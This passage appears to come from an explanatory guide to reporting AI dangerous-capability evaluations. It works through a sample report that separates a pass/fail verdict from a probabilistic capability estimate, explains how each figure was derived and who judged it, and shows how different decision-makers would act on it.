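Suppose the 20 software tasks test an ability that would make a model more dangerous, and a company wants to know whether to add safeguards before release. The model has failed in the plain harness, and an outside evaluator has then run it in a better one. A report with both statements could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail. In the plain harness, with one attempt and one hour per task, the model solved 8 of 20 tasks. The threshold was 10. |
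| Capability estimate | About an 80% chance (plausible range 65% to 90%) that the model can solve at least half of such tasks, with the same time and attempts, in a suitable harness in common use. |
| Reasons for the difference | In a second harness the model solved the same 8 tasks and 5 more. In 4 of those 5, the plain harness had deleted the model's notes before it finished. |
| Basis of the 80% | If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, 13 of 20 gives a 91% chance that the rate is above half. The evaluator lowered this because several tasks come from the same software project, so the results are not fully independent. |
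| Who made each judgement | The company's test team calculated the verdict, and an auditor checked it against the run records. The outside evaluator made the estimate. The company could comment on both but change neither. |
| What would change the verdict | Proof that the team misapplied the protocol or marked an answer wrongly. |
| What would change the estimate | A run on 40 new tasks in the second harness. With 24 or more solved, the estimate would rise above 90%; with 16 or fewer, it would fall below 50%. Evidence that the model saw the original tasks in training would also lower it. |

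Anyone can repeat the calculation that gives 91%, but the evaluator reduced it to 80% using her own judgement. A reader who thinks the tasks are more independent than she does can use a higher figure. The range is also her judgement, so the report should not present it as a confidence interval.

The company in the earlier example, which should add safeguards at any probability above 10%, would add them even though the model failed. The customer who needed a probability above two-thirds could reasonably buy at 80%, but the range extends slightly below two-thirds, so he might wait for the results of the 40 new tasks. If the company had published only the verdict, both would probably have assumed the model couldn't do the work.
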